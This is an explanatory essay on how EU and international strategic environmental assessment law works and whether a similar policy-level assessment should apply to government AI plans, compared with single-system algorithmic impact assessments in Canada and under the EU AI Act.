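# Strategic environmental assessment as a model for assessing AI policy

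## How strategic environmental assessment works

In a strategic environmental assessment (SEA), a public authority studies the likely environmental effects of a plan or programme, and sometimes a policy or law, before adopting it. SEA developed from environmental impact assessment (EIA), which examines a single project, such as a dam or a wind farm, before the authorities approve it. European Union law requires SEA for many public plans, as does a United Nations treaty for the countries that have joined it. A few lawyers and impact assessment specialists have suggested applying the idea to artificial intelligence. A government would then assess its AI plans and policies in advance, as well as the individual AI systems that public bodies or companies deploy.

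### From projects to plans

The legal duty to assess environmental effects began in the United States with the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, which required federal agencies to attach a detailed statement to "proposals for legislation and other major Federal actions" that significantly affect the environment. The Environmental Law Reporter (1972) described this requirement as "a provision without a close statutory precedent". In the statement, the responsible official must set out the reasonably foreseeable effects, any unavoidable harm, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. Many other countries copied the idea, mostly for construction and industrial projects. In a typical environmental impact assessment (EIA), the developer prepares or pays for a report on the project's effects, other authorities and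 the public comment on it, and the permitting authority then decides whether to approve the project.

The American wording covers legislation as well as projects. However, *Improving Decision-Making for the Energy Transition* (Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown, 2024), a guide for practitioners from the International Association for Impact Assessment, reports that in practice governments studied impacts mainly at the project stage. That stage often comes too late. *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (Christofi, 2023) points out that earlier policy decisions may by then have settled whether the project is needed and desirable.

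Suppose that an energy ministry divides its coastal waters into zones and opens six of them to wind farms. A company that later applies to build in one of the six can change its turbines or reroute its cable, but it cannot move to a zone that the ministry has closed. Its environmental impact assessment (EIA) will describe the harm in a zone that the ministry chose years before.

Project assessment is also too narrow to capture cumulative effects, which arise from many actions together even if each is minor. Six wind farms may drive a seabird colony from most of its feeding ground, even if each one alone would take only a small part. EU law on EIA requires developers to consider how their project's effects add to those of other projects, but only projects that already exist or have been approved. This leaves out wind farms that will result from the plan but that nobody has yet applied to build.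 Small projects may escape assessment altogether, as Christofi notes, and accumulated pressure can push an ecosystem past a tipping point from which it hardly recovers.

American courts now read the project-level duty even more narrowly. On 29 May 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (SCOTUSblog, 2025) that a federal board reviewing a new railway did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place. The ruling makes it harder to rely on a project review to assess the combined effects of several projects.

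Several countries, including Australia, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, began to introduce SEA as a separate process in the late 1980s and 1990s. The EU followed in 2001 with a law that binds all its members.

### The SEA Directive step by step

The European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), known as the SEA Directive, gave member states until 21 July 2004 to comply. It applies only to "plans and programmes", which must meet two conditions under Article 2(a). A national, regional or local authority must prepare or adopt the document, or prepare it for adoption by parliament or government through a legislative procedure, and legislative, regulatory or administrative provisions must require it. The directive therefore does not normally cover a paper that a minister publishes purely on the minister's own initiative, although the Court of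 Justice of the European Union has interpreted "required" to include plans that the law regulates but does not make compulsory.

Article 3(2) makes an assessment automatic for plans that meet that definition, belong to a listed sector such as agriculture, energy, telecommunications or land use, and "set the framework for future development consent" of projects on the EU's EIA lists. Development consent is the official permission to go ahead with a project. A plan sets the framework for it by fixing, for instance, where projects may go, how large they may be or how they must operate. Plans also qualify if they need assessment under the EU's Habitats Directive because of their likely effect on protected sites. If a national energy statute requires the ministry to draw up its wind plan, the plan meets every test, because a public authority prepares it, energy is a listed sector, and the zones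 determine where the state will permit wind farms.

Article 3(8) exempts financial and budget plans from the Directive, as well as plans whose sole purpose is to serve national defence or civil emergency. A map of naval firing ranges is exempt, and so is the budget for turbine subsidies, even if the subsidies do more than the zoning to determine how many turbines are built. A marine plan that reserves one area for the navy and opens six to wind farms is still covered, because defence is not its sole purpose.

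Authorities screen borderline plans to decide whether they need an assessment. Under Article 3(3) to (5), these are minor modifications to plans, plans for small local areas, and plans outside the listed sectors that still set a framework for project consents. Member states may screen case by case, by type of plan, or both. They must use the criteria in Annex II, which include the probability and reversibility of the effects, their cumulative nature and the vulnerability of the area. They must also consult the environmental authorities and publish their conclusion, with reasons if they decide against an assessment. The full wind plan would skip screening, but a later amendment that moved the edge of one zone by a kilometre would go through it.

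The environmental report, required by Article 5 and Annex I, is the core of the procedure. It describes the current state of the environment and how the environment would probably change without the plan, as a baseline. It then identifies and evaluates the plan's likely significant effects, including, under a footnote to the annex, secondary, cumulative and synergistic effects, short-term and long-term, positive and negative. The authority must also describe how it would prevent, reduce or offset the harm, disclose any gaps in knowledge or technique, and add a non-technical summary. For the wind plan, the report would give the number of birds now feeding in the six zones, project how that number would change without the plan, and estimate the combined effect of all the planned wind farms.

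Annex I lists subjects ranging from biodiversity, soil and climatic factors to population, human health and cultural heritage. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention employment, discrimination or privacy. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown treat social effects as an integral part of SEA, and some development banks make this explicit by calling it "strategic environmental and social assessment". This view of good practice goes further than the Directive's text.

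The report must evaluate "reasonable alternatives" as well as the plan itself, taking into account the plan's objectives and geographical scope. The ministry might compare zones farther from the coast, or fewer zones with larger turbines. Which alternatives count as reasonable depends largely on how the ministry has worded its objective. If the aim is a given amount of offshore wind power, alternatives such as solar power or lower demand will probably look unreasonable, and the assessment will not consider whether the offshore wind power is needed, even though it was supposed to.

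The authority then consults on the draft plan and the report. Under Article 6, it must make them available to environmental authorities and the public, including relevant non-governmental organisations, and give them "an early and effective opportunity within appropriate time frames" to respond. The Directive sets no specific number of days. If the wind farms could harm birds or fisheries in a neighbouring member state, Article 7 entitles that state to the documents and to consultations before the plan is adopted.

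Article 8 then requires the authority to take the report and the comments into account while it prepares the plan, before adopting it or submitting it to the legislature. Once it has adopted the plan, Article 9 requires it to publish a statement explaining how it integrated environmental considerations, how it dealt with the opinions it received, and why it chose this plan over the other reasonable alternatives. In this statement, the ministry would have to explain why it kept the zone nearest the seabird colony. Article 10 requires member states to monitor the significant effects of carrying out the plan, partly to catch unforeseen harm early enough to act. If the birds desert the area faster than the report predicted, the state should find out in time to respond.

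The body that wants the plan usually runs the assessment. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown report that governments generally commission outside experts to do the work, and that only a few countries require a formal technical review of the result before approval. They say a full SEA usually takes six to twelve months and a rapid, mainly desk-based one takes one or two. They also cite a survey of 201 British authorities from the Directive's first year in the United Kingdom, in which most assessments took about 70 to 80 person-days.

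Pressure to shorten the process has grown, partly because of AI. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed data centres and "AI factories" among the strategic sectors that need faster environmental assessment. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025), the regulation would set maximum time limits for assessments under both the SEA and the EIA Directives. The Commission presents it as complementing those directives, not modifying them. Parliament adopted its position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, an AI-written vote tracker, and negotiations with the member states were still to come. The proposal deals with AI only as buildings that need permits and does not cover the effects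 of the software that runs in them.

### A procedural duty

None of these articles forbids a harmful plan. Recital 9 describes the Directive as "of a procedural nature", and Article 8 requires the ministry to take the findings into account but not to follow them. If the assessment finds that the ministry's preferred zone will ruin a seabird colony, the ministry can still decide that cheap electricity matters more and adopt the plan. It complies as long as it has carried out each step and published its reasons.

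Other laws set the limits on the outcome. The Habitats Directive, for example, restricts plans that would damage protected sites, and Article 11 of the SEA Directive leaves such requirements in force. The American act works similarly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the Supreme Court in the 2025 railway case that it is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as E&E News reported in *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*.

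A procedural duty can still constrain an authority. Opponents can challenge a plan in court if the authority skipped a step, and completing every step requires it to publish the predicted harm and its reasoning. It is less certain that this changes many decisions. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown, who promote SEA, list limited influence on decisions among its current shortcomings.

### The SEA Protocol and the treatment of policies

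The Directive's international counterpart is the *Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment*, a treaty negotiated under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Governments adopted it in Kiev in May 2003. It needed sixteen ratifications and entered into force on 11 July 2010. Any UN member may join with the approval of the existing parties, so the treaty can extend beyond Europe.

For plans and programmes, the Protocol follows the Directive closely, with similar definitions and the same exclusions for defence, civil emergencies and budgets. It puts more emphasis on health, which the Directive includes as one item in a list of subjects. The Protocol repeats the phrase "environmental, including health" almost throughout, and Article 9 requires each party to consult health authorities as well as environmental ones. It is also a little firmer on timing, because Article 8 requires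 that the public be able to take part "when all options are open". The energy ministry would therefore have to consult health officials about issues such as construction noise along the coast, and open the discussion before it had settled on its six zones.

The Protocol also deals with policies and legislation, which the Directive does not cover as such. Under Article 13, each party "shall endeavour to ensure" that environmental and health concerns are incorporated into its proposals for policies and laws, but only "to the extent appropriate". Parties must consider which of the Protocol's principles and elements to apply, and must report on their work under the article. They need not write an environmental report on a policy, consult the public on it or publish reasons for adopting it. Countries may go further in their own law. The text of the American act, for example, covers proposals for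 legislation.

Binding international and EU law thus covers plans and programmes but largely leaves the assessment of policies to each government's discretion. This matters for the analogy with AI, which is usually drawn with policies in mind. A national AI strategy that set targets for automated decisions in welfare offices and loosened the rules on sharing medical data would almost certainly fall outside the SEA Directive, even if a statute required the government to write it, because it would set no framework for approving projects on the EIA lists. The Directive could well cover a regional plan that reserved land for data centres. A legal duty to assess the AI strategy would have to be written largely from scratch, with Article 13 as a weak precedent.

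Methods are also less settled at the policy level. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown write that an SEA of a policy has little in common with the linear, technical routine of an EIA, because policies are general and rarely specify activities. They consider it impossible to measure a change from the baseline and attribute it to a high-level policy. They recommend asking instead whether the policy would help or hinder a set of environmental and social objectives. This test is workable but less precise than a measurement such as a bird count, and its result depends heavily on who chooses the objectives.

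### Tiering

SEA works alongside EIA through tiering. The assessment of a plan settles broad questions, so later project assessments can cover only project-specific issues. Under Article 4(3) of the Directive, member states are to avoid duplicating assessments within a hierarchy of plans. Article 5(2) allows an authority to leave a matter to another level if it is better assessed there, and Article 5(3) allows it to reuse information from elsewhere.

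In the wind example, the ministry would compare the zones and estimate the total loss of feeding ground. It could also propose a ceiling on disturbance from all the wind farms together. A company applying to build in one zone would take the zone and the ceiling as given, and its EIA would concentrate on foundations, piling noise and the cable's route to shore. Dalal-Clayton and Scott-Brown consider such thresholds a better way to control cumulative effects than leaving each developer to work out those effects alone. They add that a good SEA can remove the need for separate EIAs of many small, similar projects. EU law limits this benefit, because Article 11 leaves the requirements of the EIA Directive in place.

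Tiering can leave a question unassessed at both the plan and project levels. A ministry can put off an awkward question to the project stage, where the developers may answer that the plan has already decided it. The Directive's rules against duplication do little to prevent this, because they address only work that is done at both levels.

The closest counterpart in AI to a project-level EIA is the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the likely effects of one automated or AI system, usually made before the system is used. Both assess one case at a time, and Christofi found that the related human rights assessments of digital projects often do not mention cumulative effects.

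## The case for assessing AI plans and policies

A policy-level AI assessment would cover a government plan, programme, policy or law on AI, including the combined effects of the systems it would bring about. A few authors argue for one by analogy with SEA. Some are impact assessment specialists, who see automation as a form of development with side effects like any other. The others are two legal scholars at KU Leuven in Belgium, who are concerned about harm that builds up across many systems. Both groups think the law misses these wider effects, but they differ a good deal on how much of SEA to borrow.

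### Automation as a subject for SEA

In 2018 Jiří Dusík, then with the United Nations Development Programme, and four colleagues wrote a scoping paper, *Strategic Environmental and Social Assessment of Automation*. They proposed applying SEA to the policies, plans and programmes that enable automation, which they defined as AI, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing and networked sensors. Of the specialists' proposals, this one relies most directly on SEA. In *What Effect Will Automation Have on the Environment?*, an article for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a Canadian think tank, Dusík and Barry Sadler described the paper as preliminary and invited other experts to comment and suggest next steps.

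Some effects of automation do not come from any single machine, which is the main reason to look for them at the level of plans. Bond and Dusík (2019), in *Impact assessment for the 21st century*, reprint a table of such possible effects from the scoping work. Autonomous vehicles may use less energy per journey but also lead to more travel and urban sprawl. AI could improve environmental forecasting while raising total demand for electricity. If automation eliminates jobs in poorer exporting countries, workers may move back to the countryside and put more pressure on natural resources there. A firm that sells factory robots has no reason to study land use on another continent, but a government writing an automation strategy could at least consider it. The table does not estimate how large or likely these effects are.

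Dusík, Alan Bond and Sadler presented the case to a wider audience in IISD's *Should We Have Impact Assessments for Disruptive Technologies?* They ask readers to imagine that builders fence off a neighbourhood park and refuse to say why. When the fence comes down, residents find a waste incinerator. The local authority tells them that the developer did not have to study or disclose any risks, and that commercial confidentiality protects the whole scheme. Environmental law now prevents this in most countries. But the article says no comparable duty applied to technology businesses, even when Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed to develop part of Toronto's waterfront and collect data on people's movements there. They call this a "pre-NEPA" phase, after the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969.

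The incinerator story is a better argument for EIA than for SEA. An incinerator is a project, as was the Toronto development, and the obvious remedy is to make each developer study and disclose the effects of its own project. The article mentions SEA only in a background box. Governments have also done more to check individual AI systems since the article appeared. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) lists the United States, the EU, China and India among those that require or encourage audits, impact assessments or similar checks. "Pre-NEPA" is therefore less accurate for individual systems than it was, but it still describes AI plans and policies fairly well.

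Bond and Dusík suggest two legal routes, which a government could combine. One is to formalise technology assessment, which an American definition from 1971 describes as the systematic study of how introducing, extending or modifying a technology affects society, with an emphasis on effects that are "unintended, indirect, and delayed". Technology assessment developed alongside EIA in the United States, but largely without legislation, so nobody settled who had to carry out assessments, pay for them or enforce their findings. The field's professional society failed financially. The International Association for Impact Assessment grew out of it, and its founders were advised to keep "technology assessment" out of the name in case it put off other kinds of assessor.

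The other route is to extend existing assessment laws to new technologies. These laws usually apply to listed types of project, and the lists omit emerging technologies, which also keep changing. Either route could apply to a single product, a government programme or both, and the letter does not specify which.

The letter also asks for something that SEA does not provide, namely that courts enforce the duty to identify and assess significant effects, including cumulative ones, and not just the procedural steps. It concedes that global trends are hard to capture even in a strategic assessment. The specialists who would extend the environmental model to AI therefore think the model needs repair.

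### Harm to society as a whole

The legal scholars start from the limits of lawsuits. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest suffers. Suppose a facial recognition system is biased against people of colour. A person it wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. The harms to all such people add up to collective harm. Societal harm affects an interest everyone shares, in this case living in a society that treats its citizens equally. People the system never scans have that interest too, so societal harm is more than the sum of the harms to individuals.

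Smuha gives two further examples. Political campaigns can use AI to profile and manipulate voters, which damages elections for everyone, including people who never saw a targeted message. Public officials can come to rely on AI recommendations that they do not understand and have no time to check, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with those officials.

European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge such practices, and Smuha identifies three reasons why they may not. In the "knowledge gap problem", people do not know that a system has harmed them, or cannot prove it, because its workings are hidden. In the "threshold problem", they know about the harm, but it is too small to justify the cost of a court case. In the "egocentrism problem", they have accepted a practice that may harm society in return for something they want, such as a free service. In each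 case, the societal harm can continue without anyone having a good reason or a legal right to stop it.

Pollution raises similar difficulties, since its cumulative effects may take years to appear and perhaps no single resident can show a serious injury. Environmental law has therefore developed mechanisms that do not depend on proof of personal harm, and Smuha recommends that EU policymakers consider three of them for AI. The first is public oversight, including mandatory impact assessments open to public comment. The second is public monitoring by a body that would gather independent information on AI's effects on society, much as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. The third is a set of procedural rights modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public rights in environmental matters. With these rights, anyone could obtain information about the AI systems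 that public bodies use, comment on proposed AI projects, and go to court if an authority skipped a proper assessment.

Smuha's proposal barely draws on SEA. Smuha mentions the SEA Directive only in a footnote, next to the EIA Directive, to support a sentence about assessments of "programmes and projects". The assessments proposed for AI are of "AI applications", not programmes. A public body considering an AI system would assess its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law before designing or buying it, publish the result and invite comments. This process closely resembles an EIA but examines different effects. If twelve agencies each bought a system under one national programme, they would produce twelve assessments, and nobody would have to assess the programme.

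Smuha's account of societal harm therefore supports policy-level assessment better than the proposed remedy does. Smuha argues that such harm typically comes from widespread or repeated use, and that responsibility is spread across component makers, the staff of each organisation and whole networks of organisations. The article also criticises the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act for judging each high-risk system in isolation and ignoring cumulative and long-term effects. An assessment of one application could try to consider these effects, but the agency writing it may not know what other agencies are planning. The proposed monitoring body would have a wider view, but would mostly see the effects after the systems were in use.

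Smuha says that the comparison does not always hold. A new law would also need a basis in the EU treaties, and the article leaves open which one. There is some precedent for working around this, since the EU passed its first environmental laws under its general power over the internal market and gained an explicit environmental power only later.

Other authors have since used the idea of societal harm without moving to the level of policy. Thomas and colleagues apply the three categories to the whole AI supply chain, from cobalt mining and low-paid data labelling to the energy used to train models. Their remedies are mainly tools that companies run themselves, such as audits, certification and sustainable investing, though they accept that these are not enough.

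### Many acceptable projects in one city

Christofi makes the fullest use of strategic environmental assessment, in a paper about "smart cities", which use sensors, data and algorithms to run public services. Few cities become smart through a single master plan. The paper cites an earlier study of Amsterdam that counted 321 separate initiatives and found no central strategy behind them.

The paper uses two terms from environmental assessment to describe how the effects of such projects accumulate. A "stressor" is an action that puts pressure on something, such as a new road or mine. A "valued component" is the thing under pressure, such as water quality. In a smart city, the projects are the stressors and the residents' fundamental rights are the valued components.

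Human rights law allows an authority to restrict many rights as long as the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and authorities normally judge this one project at a time. Suppose a city installs cameras at busy junctions for safety and deletes the footage quickly. It then puts sensors in its parks to learn how people exercise, and the transport company measures crowding at its stops. Later, the city adds noise meters that dim the street lights when people are loud at night. (The Belgian city of Leuven has had projects like the ones in the parks and the street lights.) Each project has a reasonable purpose and might well count as proportionate. But together they could leave residents with few public places where nobody tracks or nudges them, and anyone who combined the data might be able to identify individuals. Christofi concludes that projects can each be proportionate and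 still restrict a right disproportionately when combined.

More speculatively, the damage could spread from privacy to other rights, for example if people stopped going to demonstrations because they felt watched. The paper cites research in which Amsterdam residents described a feeling of "hypervisibility", but acknowledges that nobody knows whether they avoid public spaces as a result.

Existing procedures are poorly suited to finding such effects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Christofi finds that neither the regulation nor the official guidance explicitly requires the assessor to consider how the processing interacts with other existing or future operations. The GDPR also does not require assessments to be published, so a city trying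 to add up the effects might be unable to read the earlier ones. Courts are also reluctant to consider future effects. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London, ruling on a police trial of facial recognition in South Wales, declined to consider "hypothetical scenarios which may arise in the future".

Developers already have to consider some cumulative effects in an ordinary EIA, but Christofi sees two advantages in SEA. The authorities that take part may hold data and expertise that a private developer lacks. An SEA can also use scenarios and qualitative judgement where detailed data do not exist, as will often be the case with rights.

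The first recommendation is that cities establish a baseline by finding out which technologies they already have, because nobody can judge the pressure on a right without knowing its sources. Amsterdam requires everyone who collects data with devices in public spaces to report them to the municipality, which keeps a register of sensors. New York set up a task force to document automated decisions. Christofi says that every city with many such projects should consider something similar. Cities should also voluntarily publish the impact assessments of individual projects, as the Dutch data protection authority has urged. Even a narrow data protection assessment would help, since it is probably the only assessment most projects have.

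Residents should also take part, because their fears and perceptions are evidence of how serious the effects are. One method is the "walkshop". Researchers in Brussels led groups of citizens along set routes through Belgian cities, explained the technology they passed and recorded the participants' reactions.

The last recommendation, which draws on SEA, is that municipalities adopt a rule, binding or not, that subjects their smart city strategies to a similar participatory procedure. The city would map its existing projects and the current state of residents' rights. In the strategy, it would then set out the relevant rights objectives, explain how it had considered them, examine the likely cumulative effects, and provide measures to reduce the harm. One authority, perhaps the municipality, would lead the work and request information from bodies such as the transport and waste authorities.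 It could also consult data protection authorities, equality bodies and civil society groups, much as environmental authorities are consulted in an SEA.

This is a policy-level assessment, although for cities and not for national governments. The paper's outline does not mention comparing alternatives or monitoring the results, but a procedure modelled on SEA would presumably include both. A harder problem is that SEA needs a plan to assess. A city with hundreds of unconnected projects and no strategy, as the study found in Amsterdam, would have the cumulative effects but would need to write a strategy before anything triggered the procedure.

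### An example with twelve systems

Christofi applies the same reasoning to welfare. Employment agencies may use software to estimate who is likely to find work, and benefit offices may use it to flag suspected fraud. If many of these tools are biased against the same groups, such as poorer people or immigrants, together they create a systematic disadvantage that is harder to justify than the disadvantage from any one tool.

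How many people a group of AI systems wrongly flags depends on whether the systems' errors fall on the same people. Suppose, as an invented example, that a national programme introduces twelve systems to screen benefit claims for fraud. All twelve screen the same 100,000 honest claimants, and each wrongly flags 2% of them. If the errors are independent, a claimant has a 98% chance of avoiding a wrongful flag from each system, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 21.5%. If the errors all fall on the same people, perhaps because every system uses the same faulty register of debts, 2% of claimants are flagged twelve times and the rest are never flagged.

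| Among 100,000 honest claimants | Independent errors | Errors on the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags from each system | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful flags in total | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| People flagged at least once | about 21,500 | 2,000 |
| People flagged at least twice | about 2,300 | 2,000 |
| People flagged twelve times | practically none | 2,000 |

Each system has the same figures in both cases. Twelve separate assessments could all correctly report an error rate of 2%, and a minister who read them all still would not know whether the programme would inconvenience a fifth of claimants or subject 2,000 people to constant investigation. Real programmes would probably fall between the two, and few claimants would face all twelve systems.

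An assessment of the whole programme would start with a baseline, including how many honest claimants caseworkers already investigate by mistake and which screening tools are already in use. It would then compare alternatives, such as introducing four systems instead of twelve, checking claims at random, or simplifying the forms that lead people to make mistakes. An agency assessing its own system would normally take the programme as given. The ministry could also trace the systems' data sources. If nine of the systems used the same register, it could have the register corrected before any of them went into operation.

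After the launch, the ministry could monitor how often each person was flagged across all the systems. It might set a limit, similar to the ceiling on disturbance from several wind farms, so that nobody who had been cleared twice in a year faced a third investigation unless an official had reviewed the case. But counting flags per person means linking records from different agencies, an intrusion on privacy that would have to be weighed in the assessment. A conscientious agency could raise some of these issues in its own assessment, but it would rarely have the other agencies' data or the power to change the programme.

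### Recent work on wider effects

Work from 2025 and 2026 also calls for broader assessments, mostly with an environmental focus. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which covers AI systems that serve as shared public resources, argues that a meaningful assessment must extend from the individual component to the larger system in which its effects arise. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) adds that assessors should examine how effects at different levels interact, who benefits and who bears the burdens.

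Another paper, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), recommends comparing an AI application with the same activity over the same period without AI. This resembles the baseline in an SEA. The paper makes the comparison for a single application, but a government could also make it for a programme.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make the most demanding proposal in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert report that the German research ministry funded. The report focuses more on environmental harm from AI's place in the economy than on harm from the electricity and water that AI consumes. In one case study, an expert described how India's state oil company used AI to choose three drilling sites, all of which proved productive. The software's electricity use is a poor measure of its effect on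 the climate, which depends mostly on how much extra oil and gas companies extract with such tools. The authors acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol, and the case studies draw on a total of six interviews.

Schön and colleagues recommend mandatory assessments of life-cycle and systemic risks as a condition for releasing a model, deploying AI on a large scale or greatly expanding infrastructure. The assessments would include a proportionality test that weighs the social benefits against the harm to the environment and to justice. This would be stricter than SEA if failing the test could block the decision. The proposal is also less clearly aimed at government policy, because they designed their framework to analyse individual AI systems. A programme like the one with twelve fraud-screening systems might count as large-scale deployment,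 depending on how the law defined the term, but a national strategy that only encouraged agencies to buy AI probably would not.

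## The case for assessing single systems, and the case against impact assessment

Most rules that require AI assessments cover one system at a time, for good practical reasons. Anyone proposing to assess whole AI programmes also has to answer critics who think impact assessment is the wrong tool for AI, and officials who could say they already study their policies before adopting them.

### One system and one responsible agency

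In 2018 the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for US public agencies. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew on the environmental impact statement, which American law requires for major federal actions. They conceded that these statements had "by no means solved" environmental problems, but noted that many people credit them with making federal agencies take environmental values more seriously.

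Under their proposal, an agency would begin its assessment before signing a contract. It would publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", describe the purpose, reach and timetable of the system it wanted, and assess it for errors, bias and harm to particular communities. It would also plan how outside researchers could study the system later. The public would then comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct. The requirements would apply to donated systems as well as purchased ones. The data analysis company Palantir had donated its software to the New Orleans police, which made it less visible to the city council.

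When an agency assesses a single system, it is clear who is responsible, there is a specific system to study, and the agency can still change its decision. In the invented example of twelve fraud-screening systems, an agency buying one of them could run it on past claims, find that it wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants, and make the supplier improve it or cancel the purchase. If the agency did nothing, the public would know whom to blame. A ministry assessing the whole programme might not yet have chosen the systems, in which case it could not test them.

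Reisman and colleagues would also have each agency list its existing and proposed systems. Such lists would supply much of the baseline that Christofi wants cities to compile, but each system would still have its own assessment.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the result. The assessment is an online questionnaire. One version had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

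The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives each answer points, weighted by how much risk it adds or removes. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score and the mitigation answers to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department may deduct 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, places the system at one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the range.

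Suppose the highest possible score is 200 and a system scores 104, or 52%. This puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. With enough mitigation, the score falls to 88.4, or about 44%, and the system drops to Level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. A department whose system scores near a boundary therefore has a reason to reduce the risks, but also to answer the questions in its own favor.

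The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* assesses a machine-learning tool that helps manage employment insurance work. The tool received a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or publish a notice. That may be sensible for one low-risk tool. But each score covers only one project, so twelve such projects could all stay at Level I even if they affected the same people.

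Publication does help outsiders. A Canadian immigration lawyer interviewed for a World Privacy Forum study featured by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses the published assessments to find out how algorithms affect clients' cases. Public participation is weaker than in AI Now's proposal. Departments earn mitigation points for consulting others, but the examples in an older description, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, are specialists such as legal and privacy advisers.

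### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act contains a similar duty, which does not yet apply. Article 27 requires certain "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits, except running critical infrastructure. Under Recital 96, it applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as education or housing, and some others, including banks and insurers.

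The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The Act does not require them to consult the public on a draft. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public at least on the standard questionnaire that deployers will use.

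Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force six days before that date and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators explained that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

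The new law also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This saves work, but it may carry over the neglect of combined effects that Christofi found in data protection assessments. Member states may be able to correct this. According to the legal analysis *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Article 27 sets a minimum, and they may require more of their public authorities.

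### Attempts to widen the assessment

Some assessments of single systems already include questions about wider effects. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drafted a human rights assessment for the Council of Europe that covers cumulative impacts. Assessors consider, for example, whether a system could do wider harm in combination with others that serve a similar purpose. The question is useful, but a single agency often lacks the information to answer it or the power to act on the answer.

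EU law also gives some large companies wider duties. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. They must also assess these risks before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them. Independent auditors check the companies' compliance, and the companies publish reports.

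Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested technical standards for these models and instead referred providers to a code of practice.

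These duties fall between the assessment of a system and the assessment of a policy. A platform has to consider effects on an entire electorate, including people who do not use the platform, which is close to Smuha's idea of societal harm. But each company examines only its own services or models. If an education ministry planned to put AI tutors from five companies into every school, each provider might assess its own model, but neither law would require the ministry to assess the plan.

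### The objection from cost and delay

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thinks AI Now chose a bad model. In an article for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that environmental assessment treats large building projects as "presumed guilty" and has made it harder to build in the United States. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, although agencies handle the great majority of federal actions through much shorter reviews.

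Ball's main argument in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* is about how much anyone can know in advance. Ball accepts that an assessment may make sense for a bank that trains a model to predict which applicants will repay their loans, because the model has one task and the bank's old records may reflect past discrimination. The project is also already slow and expensive, so some extra paperwork does little harm.

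A general-purpose model has no such fixed task. Ball imagines a dentist who asks such a model for help with invoices and routine forms. Within a minute, the model has automated the paperwork and used the patient records to design a pricing scheme that could raise revenue by 11% to 14%. The new prices might affect some protected groups more than others, so under a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act the dentist would probably have to write an impact assessment first. The assessment would have to describe the purpose, intended uses and benefits of a system the dentist has just begun to understand. The dentist could learn more by using the system, but would not be allowed to use it until the assessment was written.

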